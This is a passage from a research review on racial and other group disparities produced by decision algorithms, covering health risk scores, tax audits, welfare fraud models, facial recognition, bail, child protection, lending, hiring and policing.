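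American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial scores to help decide who gets a place. Such scores cover about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used scores, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital.

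The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their medical costs for the next. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of predicted costs for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. These measurements matter because a count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor.

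Yet the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. An auditor who checked the score's calibration against cost would have found little wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. If one group gets less care for the same illness, an accurate prediction of cost will understate that group's needs.

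Obermeyer and his co-authors tested how much the label mattered by building three models that used the same data and training method but predicted different outcomes. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
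| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients and identified more of the sickest people, but fewer of the most expensive ones. The researchers accept that predicting cost was reasonable for a programme meant partly to save money. They add that because these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, predicting avoidable cost might suit even that aim better.

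The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which removing the bias raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. It used patients' actual illnesses, which a model would have to predict, so 46.5 percent is not a forecast of what training a model on a new label would achieve.

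Doctors did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the figure to 26.9 percent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. This reduction was measured in a test and does not show a change in who received care. The company and the researchers planned to put an improved label into a later version. Moving the threshold would not have solved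 the problem, because Black patients were underrepresented in the simulation at every threshold above the median.

### Who gets a tax audit

The choice of what to predict also matters in American tax enforcement. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so it cannot directly count audits by race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) analysed 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits. They used first names, surnames and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black.

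They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The weighted method counts someone with an 80 percent probability of being Black as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one. The linear method fits a straight line to audit rates against that probability and takes the difference between the line's values at 0 and 100 percent.

Suppose two neighbourhoods of equal size are 80 and 20 percent Black, and a researcher estimates residents' race from their neighbourhood alone. In the first, the IRS audits 3.3 percent of Black residents and 1.3 percent of the others. In the second, it audits 3.0 and 1.0 percent. The true gap between Black and other residents across both neighbourhoods is 2.18 percentage points. The researcher sees only each neighbourhood's overall audit rate, 2.9 percent in the first and 1.4 percent in the second. From these, the weighted method gives a gap of 0.90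 points and the linear method gives 2.50.

The true gap lies between the two estimates if Black taxpayers are audited more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black, and if audit rates rise with that probability among people of the same race. The researchers checked both conditions against about 2.5 million tax records that they had matched to North Carolina voters' self-reported race. Both held for taxpayers as a whole.

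The results imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The weighted method gives the smaller gap, with estimated audit rates of 1.24 percent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent for others.

Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers that is larger for those with children. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it, and claimants face more audits, but in the study's main breakdown this accounts for only about a fifth of the gap. The IRS also audited an estimated 3.00 percent of Black claimants, compared with 1.04 percent of other claimants. An audit can harm people even if their claim is valid, because the IRS often withholds the refund until the audit ends, and claimants who do not answer its letter generally lose the credit.

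Software selected most of these returns without using race, so unequal treatment is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The amount of unpaid tax does not explain it either. Black claimants tended to underreport more, but the IRS still audited them more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

Ordinary audit records have the selective labels problem, so Elzayn and colleagues compared selection rules on returns that the IRS had chosen at random for research audits. They simulated rules that each audited 1.45 percent of claimants, the actual rate in 2014.

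| How the IRS would choose returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest total underpayment, if known | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, if known | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

Switching from overclaimed credits to total underpayment reverses the racial gap. The largest underpayments usually come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough to claim the credit, and these people are disproportionately non-Black. Overclaimed credits more often involve a child who does not qualify, an error that appeared on 26.6 percent of Black claimants' returns and 16.3 percent of others'. The rules on family structure probably contribute to this difference, because someone who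 helps support an unmarried partner's child may not be allowed to claim that child.

Public documents describe the main IRS selection program as a search for people who do not qualify for the credits they claim, and the simulated rule with that aim came closest to the actual audit rates. The gap therefore comes largely from a decision about which errors to pursue.

Designers must also choose whether a model predicts the size of an error or only the chance that there is one. This choice affects racial differences in audit rates but does not explain the actual gap. The researchers tested models that predicted whether an audit would find an error of at least $100. Compared with models that predicted the amount, these raised Black claimants' relative audit rate when the target was total underpayment and lowered it when the target was overclaimed credits.

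Weaknesses in the data may explain part of the gap. Choosing the largest credit overclaims with perfect knowledge would produce a gap of 1.08 points, but choosing them by prediction produced a gap of 1.75 points. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is related to a child, and a father's valid claim is harder to verify if the record doesn't name him. The father's name was missing for 53.6 percent of the children claimed by Black taxpayers, compared with 36.9 percent for others. When the researchers removed six features that were unevenly distributed by race, their model's gap shrank with little loss of performance.

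Changing the aim would cost money, because auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. The extra tax found would exceed the extra cost, but the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants with its existing staff.

After an earlier version of the study appeared, the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told senators in May 2023 that the agency's own initial research supported the finding. That September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce audits by post that focused on this credit and several others. This reduces the number of people affected but does not by itself change how the agency ranks the remaining claimants.

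### Welfare fraud scores

Starting in 2017, Rotterdam ranked about 30,000 welfare recipients using a fraud-scoring model that the consultancy Accenture helped build. Each year, the city investigated roughly the 1,000 recipients with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and tested it on its training data, treating the highest-scoring tenth as flagged.

People were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged when the reporters set everyone's Dutch to poor as when they set it to good. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged, and people with money problems were more than twice as likely as people without them. When the reporters gave everyone in the data the profile of a migrant mother, more than five times as many people crossed the threshold as when they gave everyone the profile of a single Dutch man.

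These results show what raised a score, but not how often the score was wrong. The city withheld the labels, so the reporters could not check whether the groups with higher scores had broken the rules more often.

The training data had clear faults, however. Age affected the score more than any other input, and younger people scored higher, yet the data included only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample. About half the people in the training data had a recorded violation, compared with 21 percent of recipients whom the city investigated at random. Some training cases came from anonymous tips or from campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. If tips uncover more violations than campaigns do, and most tips concern women, a model can wrongly learn that women are more likely to break the rules.

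Rotterdam's threshold was a position in a ranking, and a ranking has a top 1,000 however poor the predictions are. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations without correcting the order of the list.

The city accepted the overall findings and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. It had changed the inputs four times before it paused the model in 2021. It later agreed that language was an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The model's code included a script to check whether some groups were overrepresented among high scores, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. The Municipality of Rotterdam's *Reexamining benefit recipients*, an entry in the national algorithm register, lists the model as out of use since February 2022.

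Amsterdam's tests of Smart Check showed that the first version wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. According to the Pulitzer Center, it also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women. Reweighting brought the rates for Western and non-Western applicants almost level. In internal tests, the model appeared to be 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

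Neither improvement lasted in the live pilot, which scored nearly 1,600 applications and was no better than caseworkers at finding those that deserved a closer look. Its mistakes now fell more heavily on Dutch applicants and women. Lighthouse Reports found that it also wrongly flagged parents more often, a comparison the city said it had not made.

Chance may explain part of the reversal. The pilot found a 22 percent difference between the sexes, which would be the gap if, for example, it wrongly flagged 10 percent of men and 12.2 percent of women. If each group had 800 people, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. The city also could not exactly reproduce its earlier split between training and test data, which adds some doubt.

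Reweighting also had limits that a larger pilot would not have removed. It did not change the investigators' subjective labels. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular areas.

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say that the system was not discriminating. Members of his team wanted to test it for about another year. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot instead, and later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

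Amsterdam then went back to relying on caseworkers, despite the bias it had found in their decisions. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that this choice also had bias built into it. He was right that the city still had a problem to fix, but that was not a reason to keep the model, which was no more accurate than the caseworkers. By June 2025 Amsterdam had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare decisions.

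Other European agencies have released much less. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its fraud model for bias. By 2025 campaigners were taking the agency to court, claiming that the model discriminates against disabled people and people on low incomes. Without an audit, neither side can say how often the model wrongly flags people in these groups.

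Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tested a model that checks requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the department's February 2024 analysis, which found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department withheld which groups fared worse, saying that fraudsters could exploit the details. It also said the results raised no immediate concern about discrimination because staff always made the final decision.

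### Facial recognition

In tests of facial recognition, unlike tests of welfare scores, the correct label is rarely in dispute because the testers normally know who is in each photograph. The software measures how similar two faces are and reports a possible match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold finds more of the people police are looking for but also produces more false matches.

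In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs. When deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. The gap varied greatly between developers. Some algorithms from Asian countries showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training photographs affect the gap.

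Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has since tested the systems that British police use. In 2023 it reported on NEC software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used to scan crowds for faces on a watchlist. With a match threshold of 0.6 and a list of 10,000 people, the software recognised 89 percent of the listed people who walked past and gave a false alert for about one in 6,000 of the others. At 0.6 and above, NPL found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups, but false alerts were so rare at 0.6 that the test could have missed a moderate difference. At lower thresholds, false alerts fell disproportionately on Black people.

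NPL found much larger gaps in a different tool, which police use to search the Police National Database for a face from sources such as CCTV. The Home Office published the results in December 2025. The table shows the share of searches at a low threshold that returned at least one candidate even though the person was not in the database.

| Person searched for | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
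| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

In 10,000 such searches, the software would return false candidates for about 4 white people and 990 Black women. An average for all Black people would have hidden the difference between men and women.

Raising the threshold reduced the gap but also gave police fewer leads. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police leaders had ordered a higher threshold after learning of the bias in 2024, then reversed the decision a month later when forces complained. At the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent. Some of the lost matches would have been false, so the fall overstates how many useful leads police lost.

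The Home Office said trained staff check every possible match. It had also bought a new algorithm, which NPL found could be used without statistically significant bias, and planned operational tests for early 2026. Human checking should catch many false matches, but it has not always prevented wrongful arrests.

### Which systems outsiders get to examine

The audited systems are not a random sample. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries for its series on welfare algorithms. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) reports that Rotterdam was the only city to hand over its model file, after a year of negotiations. The reporters got the training data only because officials had accidentally left it in the code of some charts.

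This selection could bias the findings in either direction. Agencies that agree to an audit, as Amsterdam did, may be more careful than those that refuse, and Amsterdam probably was, so the systems that remain hidden could be worse. But journalists and researchers look for systems they already suspect, and a serious fault is more likely to make news than a clean result. The audits are strong evidence about the systems they examined, but they cannot establish what share of all systems have similar faults. To estimate that share, regulators would have to choose systems at random and compel their operators to hand over the records.

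## Trials and natural experiments on introducing algorithms

An audit can show that a system treats groups unequally, but not whether those groups would have done better without it. To find out whether an algorithm makes outcomes more or less equal, researchers have to estimate what people would have decided without it.

### Simulated bail decisions in New York

The strongest case for algorithms is a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors, which used about 758,000 New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. Judges released about 74 percent of defendants, and about 15 percent of those released missed a court date.

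The researchers trained a model on defendants' ages, charges and criminal records to predict who would miss court. They estimated that if the city had jailed the same number of people but chosen them by predicted risk, missed court dates, which they report as "crime", would have fallen by up to 24.7 percent. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. The researchers also found gains for other offences. Much of the improvement came from the highest-risk defendants. Judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

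Nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which is the selective labels problem again. The researchers got around part of it by comparing lenient and strict judges, who receive cases more or less by chance. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 14 miss court, and a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, of whom 12 miss court. The outcomes are known for everyone released, so the algorithm can be tested by having it choose the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If five of those ten missed court, nine of the remaining 80 did, compared with 12 of the strict judge's 80.

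However, the method can test only the effect of detaining more defendants. To simulate releasing people whom judges had jailed, the researchers assumed that those people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. If judges had noticed warning signs that were missing from the files, the headline figures are too optimistic.

Summaries of the racial results are often too favourable to the algorithm. With no constraint on race, Black and Hispanic defendants would have made up about 90 percent of those the algorithm jailed, compared with 89 percent of those the judges jailed. When the researchers required the algorithm to jail each racial group at the same rate, crime would still have fallen by about 23 percent. The algorithm could therefore have narrowed the racial gap with little loss in crime reduction, but only if someone had required it to.

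### Kentucky's bail recommendations

The New York simulation assumed that judges would do what the algorithm recommended. Kentucky's experience suggests that many would not.

Kentucky has scored defendants' risk since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the points system the state introduced in March 2011. A defendant with another case pending (7 points), a past misdemeanour conviction (2), a past failure to appear (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scored 13, the top of the moderate range. If the same defendant also lacked a verified means of support, the score rose to 14, which was high risk. Judges heard only whether the risk was low, moderate or high.

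That June, a new law made release without money bail the recommendation for every defendant at low or moderate risk. About 90 percent of cases fell into those two categories, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32 percent of them. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed the recommendations, but it rose by 4 points.

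The law also created a natural experiment, because it added a recommendation for some defendants and not others while the scoring stayed the same. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared changes in bail decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with changes for high-risk ones in about 142,000 cases. The recommendation made judges considerably more likely to waive money bail. This is compatible with the small rise in releases, since some defendants would have paid their bail and gone home anyway.

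Albright thinks the recommendation shifted some of the blame from judges to the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the 2024 draft, the estimated increase in lenient decisions for defendants near the cut-off was 50 percent, while in a later version by Albright it was 30 to 40 percent. Some judges may also have ignored the risk levels until the law drew attention to them, in which case part of the effect came from the score rather than the recommendation.

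White defendants benefited more from the recommendation. Before the law, judges waived money bail for about 31 percent of white defendants and 30 percent of Black defendants. The recommendation raised the chance of a waiver by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, with standard errors (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of 2.1 and 3.7. Both groups were better off than before, but a gap opened between white and Black defendants with identical scores and recommendations.

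Most of the racial difference came from variation between judges. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges in counties with more Black defendants had followed the recommendation less often. If every judge had followed it, the statewide gap in lenient bail would have been 3.3 points, reflecting differences in risk levels, instead of the actual 9.3.

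Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the same law, published in 2018, found no effect on racial gaps in detention after allowing for different trends across regions. The apparent conflict between the findings mostly reflects a choice about what to count. Comparing defendants within counties removes the differences between counties through which white defendants gained more. That is sensible for judging whether a particular judge discriminated, but not for judging whether the reform widened inequality in Kentucky, because where people live is part of how structural inequality works.

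Stevenson and Doleac later studied the use of risk scores in sentencing in Virginia. They found no detectable fall in imprisonment or reoffending, and racial disparities grew in the courts that appeared to use the scores most, relative to other courts. Judges often departed from the scores to spare young defendants, who received high risk scores because of their age. This leniency may well be defensible, but it removes much of the gain that a simulation would predict.

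### Judges who overrule the score

Whether judges should have followed the scores more closely depends on what they know that isn't in the algorithm's data. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges handled between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges overruled the algorithm in 12 percent of the cases where it recommended release and 54 percent of those where it recommended detention.

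For each judge, the researchers compared the rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among released defendants with the rate expected if the algorithm had released the same share of people. They had to estimate the algorithm's rate, because it would have released some people whom judges jailed. Judges received cases almost at random, so the researchers could plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate, draw a line through the points and extend it to a judge who released everybody. They repeated this at different score cut-offs to estimate the algorithm's performance.

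An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6.1). On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, but that figure deserves less weight because its standard error is 14.1.

The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues and for people with similar records, so they apparently made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges, the less accurate ones said they gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford.

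About a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps among defendants equally likely to misbehave than the algorithm would have. More accurate judges also tended to have smaller gaps, so the differences among judges, at least in this city, did not fit the commonly assumed trade-off between accuracy and racial fairness.

The study compares judges who see a score with the score alone, so it doesn't show whether introducing scores helped. Its result also may not hold elsewhere. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly decided whether a judge would see a risk score in about 1,900 cases. The score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. Only one judge took part, and that judge may have been better than most.

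Public pressure does not seem to improve how judges use scores. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Afterwards they returned to their usual behavior, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. This fits Albright's view that recommendations work partly by protecting judges from blame.

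### Child protection

Child protection has produced better evidence, because agencies have let researchers randomly assign access to a score. *Better Together* reports a trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score showed the predicted chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years, based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency. It did not take account of the new allegation, which the team had just heard.

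Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, who ran the trial, randomised by household, so a family reported several times stayed in the same group. An earlier trial elsewhere had randomised by team and day, so a family became more likely to have been scored at some point with each new report, which makes any effect on children harder to detect.

The study followed 4,681 children through hospital records from the whole state. The table shows the average number of hospital visits per child when the score was not available, and how access to the score changed that number. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

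| Type of hospital visit | Visits per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six outcomes fell, but none of the declines was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. An index combining the six fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was narrowly significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the outcomes in advance, but not the method of combining them. Several other methods gave similar results, with p-values as high as 0.100. This is encouraging but not overwhelming evidence that the score helped children.

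The estimated gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and family income shrank by 50 to 80 percent, because harm fell most among children in the disadvantaged groups. But the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish these reductions from no change. Grimon and Mills had reported the reductions as highly significant in earlier versions of the paper, but withdrew that claim after tracing it to an error in how a statistical software command handled their data.

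The results for investigations were similar. Without the score, Black children with below-average risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children at similar risk, but the rates were comparable when the score was used. The change is large, but the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had little more than 20.

It is not entirely clear how the score helped, since workers did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Notes from the meetings suggest that having a summary of the family's history let teams focus more on what had changed at home. The paper's simulations indicate that following the score mechanically would have produced worse results, partly by subjecting more Hispanic and low-income families to investigation.

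Angelova and her co-authors found the opposite for most bail judges, probably in part because the judges and the Colorado teams had different information. The Colorado teams knew what the caller had alleged, often the most important fact in the case, but the algorithm did not. The bail judges generally decided before the hearing from a written report, and the algorithm's score already included much of the information in it. The Colorado teams also had to decide unanimously, which may have restrained individual prejudices.

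A newer trial gives some support to the Colorado findings. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a 14-month trial in Northampton County that gave supervisors a risk score for a random subset of 4,752 child referrals. The score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for others. It also led to fewer later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

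Children seemed to do better in both trials, but the trials suggest different reasons. In Colorado the score did not shift investigations towards high-risk children and had no detectable effect on foster care, though the trial was too small to rule one out. In Northampton County the supervisors acted on the highest scores. A foster placement is a drastic step, so whether the Northampton result is good also depends on how the children fare in care, which later maltreatment reports measure poorly.

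Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child-maltreatment hotline at another agency, where a technical fault showed staff the wrong score for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. Racial disparities stayed about the same after the agency introduced the tool and were smaller than they would have been under the algorithm alone. The hotline staff corrected errors, whereas participants in laboratory experiments on AI hiring advice mostly let them through. The staff knew the work and had their own information to check the score against.

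### Lending

Banks have used statistical scores for decades, so researchers who study lending often examine what happens when a better algorithm replaces a simpler one. More accurate predictions help people whose risk the old model overestimated and hurt those whose risk it underestimated. The two kinds of people may not be spread evenly across groups.

Suppose an old model gives eight borrowers, four from each of two groups, a 10 percent chance of default. A better model gives three borrowers in the first group an 8 percent chance and one a 16 percent chance. In the second group, it gives one borrower a 4 percent chance and three a 12 percent chance. The average is still 10 percent in both groups. But if interest rates follow risk, three of the four borrowers in the first group get cheaper loans, compared with one in the second.

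Andreas Fuster and co-authors compared a traditional statistical model of default with a machine-learning model, using data on millions of American mortgages issued from 2009 to 2013. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white and Asian borrowers to gain from switching to the machine-learning model. This was mainly because the new model combined ordinary financial facts more flexibly, and much less because it could predict borrowers' race from those facts.

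They then simulated a competitive mortgage market. Slightly more people got loans under the new model, and racial gaps in approval narrowed marginally, but gaps in interest rates widened. Whether this is progress depends on whether access to credit matters more than its price. The simulation, published in 2022, used data on real loans but did not study loan officers.

Robert Bartlett and co-authors compared human lenders with automated ones. A lender can usually defend charging minority borrowers more by pointing to a higher risk of default. The researchers avoided this problem by studying mortgages that government-backed companies guarantee. The guarantee fee depends on a published grid of credit scores and loan sizes relative to the home's value. Within a cell of the grid, the lender bears little or no extra default risk, so it can't use that risk to justify charging one borrower more than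 another.

Black and Latino borrowers still paid more. An early version of the study reported that the racial gap in interest rates was about 40 percent smaller at online lenders than at face-to-face lenders, and this figure still circulates. In the version published in 2022, the gap on conventional guaranteed mortgages was similar at online lenders and elsewhere, and it was smaller online only for some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. Algorithms remove the loan officer's reaction to a customer's appearance, but they can learn which customers are unlikely to shop around. Borrowers also choose their lenders, so people who apply online may differ from other borrowers in ways that the data do not record.

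The Paycheck Protection Program, which offered American small businesses government-guaranteed loans during the pandemic, is the clearest case of automation narrowing a racial gap in lending. Sabrina Howell and co-authors found that Black-owned firms got these loans disproportionately from automated online lenders, especially in places with more racial animosity. When some traditional banks automated their own processing, their lending to Black-owned firms rose. Automation helped by making small loans worth processing, widening the area a bank could serve and taking some decisions away from staff. The lenders faced no credit risk, so they did not need to predict who would repay, and a score that has to predict default might not have the same effect.

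### Hiring

Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman tested a remedy for the selective labels problem on job applications to a large American company. Ordinary machine learning ranks applicants by how well similar people have done before. Their alternative adds a bonus for uncertainty:

priority = predicted quality + bonus × uncertainty about the prediction

If the company has interviewed few people from a certain college or with a certain career path, the algorithm's prediction for the next one is uncertain, so the bonus is large. As the company interviews some of them and learns how they do, the bonus shrinks. Groups that the company has seldom interviewed tend to get larger bonuses, so the algorithm can have an effect without favouring any racial group.

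In the simulation, both kinds of algorithm chose applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the company's recruiters had picked to interview. The ordinary kind selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, while the exploring kind more than doubled their share. The researchers had to estimate how people who were never interviewed would have done, partly by comparing strict and lenient recruiters, much as the bail studies compare judges. The result is strong evidence that an algorithm's design affects diversity, because the two kinds had opposite effects with the same records and employer, although the company did not hire anyone this way.

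Bo Cowgill ran a field experiment in which a technology company interviewed candidates picked by an algorithm. These candidates were 14 percent more likely than those picked by human screeners to pass the interviews and get an offer, and the gains were concentrated among unconventional candidates, such as those without an elite degree or a referral. The algorithm had learned from the company's own past decisions. Cowgill attributes the gains to inconsistency in those decisions, which produced some unconventional hires whose success the algorithm could learn from.

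In two more field experiments, Mallory Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci examined recruitment for technology jobs, where most applicants are men. Telling applicants that an AI would assess them narrowed the gap between men and women in completing the application. Separately, showing human evaluators an applicant's AI score closed a gap in ratings that had favoured men. The tool's scores were not strongly biased against women, which matters because people readily follow biased advice.

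In the largest hiring trial, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm filling customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 percent more job offers, were 18 percent more likely to start a job and were 17 percent more likely to still be there after a month. Of the applicants offered a choice, 78 percent picked the AI.

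The share of applicants who reported gender discrimination nearly halved with the AI interviewer. This measures how people felt they were treated, which deserves some weight in itself, but it does not establish that the gap in offers between equally qualified men and women changed. The jobs were also entry-level and fairly standardised, which limited how much could be learned from an interview.

### Patrols in Los Angeles

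Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler studied how predictive policing affected arrests, using data from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of likely crime locations made by either an algorithm or the department's own crime analysts. The source was chosen at random, and the maps looked alike.

An earlier analysis had found that patrols using the algorithm's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4 percent, while the analysts' maps had no significant effect. The later paper, published in 2018, found no significant difference in the racial make-up of people arrested between days when patrols used the algorithm's maps and days when they used the analysts' maps. Police made more arrests in the places the algorithm marked, but those places also had more crime. After adjusting for this, the researchers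 found that arrests there were lower or unchanged.

This is the best direct evidence on the subject, and it counts against the claim that the algorithm made arrests more racially skewed than the practice it replaced. It doesn't show that the arrests were fair, because the analysts also worked from past crime reports, and both sets of maps could have sent officers disproportionately to the same minority neighbourhoods. The trial also couldn't detect a slowly growing feedback loop, because it switched between the algorithm and the analysts in the same streets, and any records from one day's patrols were available to both afterwards. Brantingham and Mohler had also helped found PredPol, the company that sold the software, which is a reason to repeat the trial independently.

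### Why gaps narrowed in some places and widened in others

An algorithm's accuracy alone does not predict whether it will widen or narrow gaps between groups. The more accurate mortgage model widened differences in interest rates, and the ordinary hiring algorithm found better candidates but selected fewer Black and Hispanic ones. Gaps narrowed more reliably where the existing process excluded people for reasons that had little to do with merit, as with small-business loans, or where designers had made equality or exploration part of the algorithm's task. In Kentucky, the outcome depended mainly on who followed the recommendations. Legislators who want a recommendation to reduce disparities would need to monitor compliance by county, and probably by judge, from the start.

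The trials are also much better at measuring average effects than effects on inequality. To learn whether a score changed the gap between two groups, researchers must estimate its effect on each group and subtract one from the other. If the groups are equal in size and equally variable, the uncertainty of that difference is twice the uncertainty of the overall effect. If one group makes up a share q of the sample, the multiplier is

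1 / √(q(1 − q))

Black children made up 3.6 percent of the Colorado sample, so the standard error for the change in the racial gap is about 5.3 times that for the overall effect. The overall effect on the harm index had a standard error of 0.025 standard deviations, which implies about 0.13 for the change in the gap. The trial could reliably distinguish that change from chance only if it exceeded roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, five times the average benefit. A finding of "no evidence of wider disparities" in a trial like this is therefore compatible with a moderate widening or narrowing. Trials in places with larger minority populations, or trials that pool several counties, would help more than another trial of the same kind.

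Long-term effects are harder to measure. The hospital records in Colorado ended three months after the trial did, and by then every new report came with a score, so there was no untreated group left for comparison. Stevenson found that Kentucky's judges gradually returned towards their old habits within a few years, which a one-year study would have missed. A trial inside one agency also cannot measure what happens when every employer in a city uses the same interviewer, when applicants learn what the software rewards, or when an agency retrains its model on decisions that the previous version influenced.

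## Checks of AI-written records and rankings against the facts

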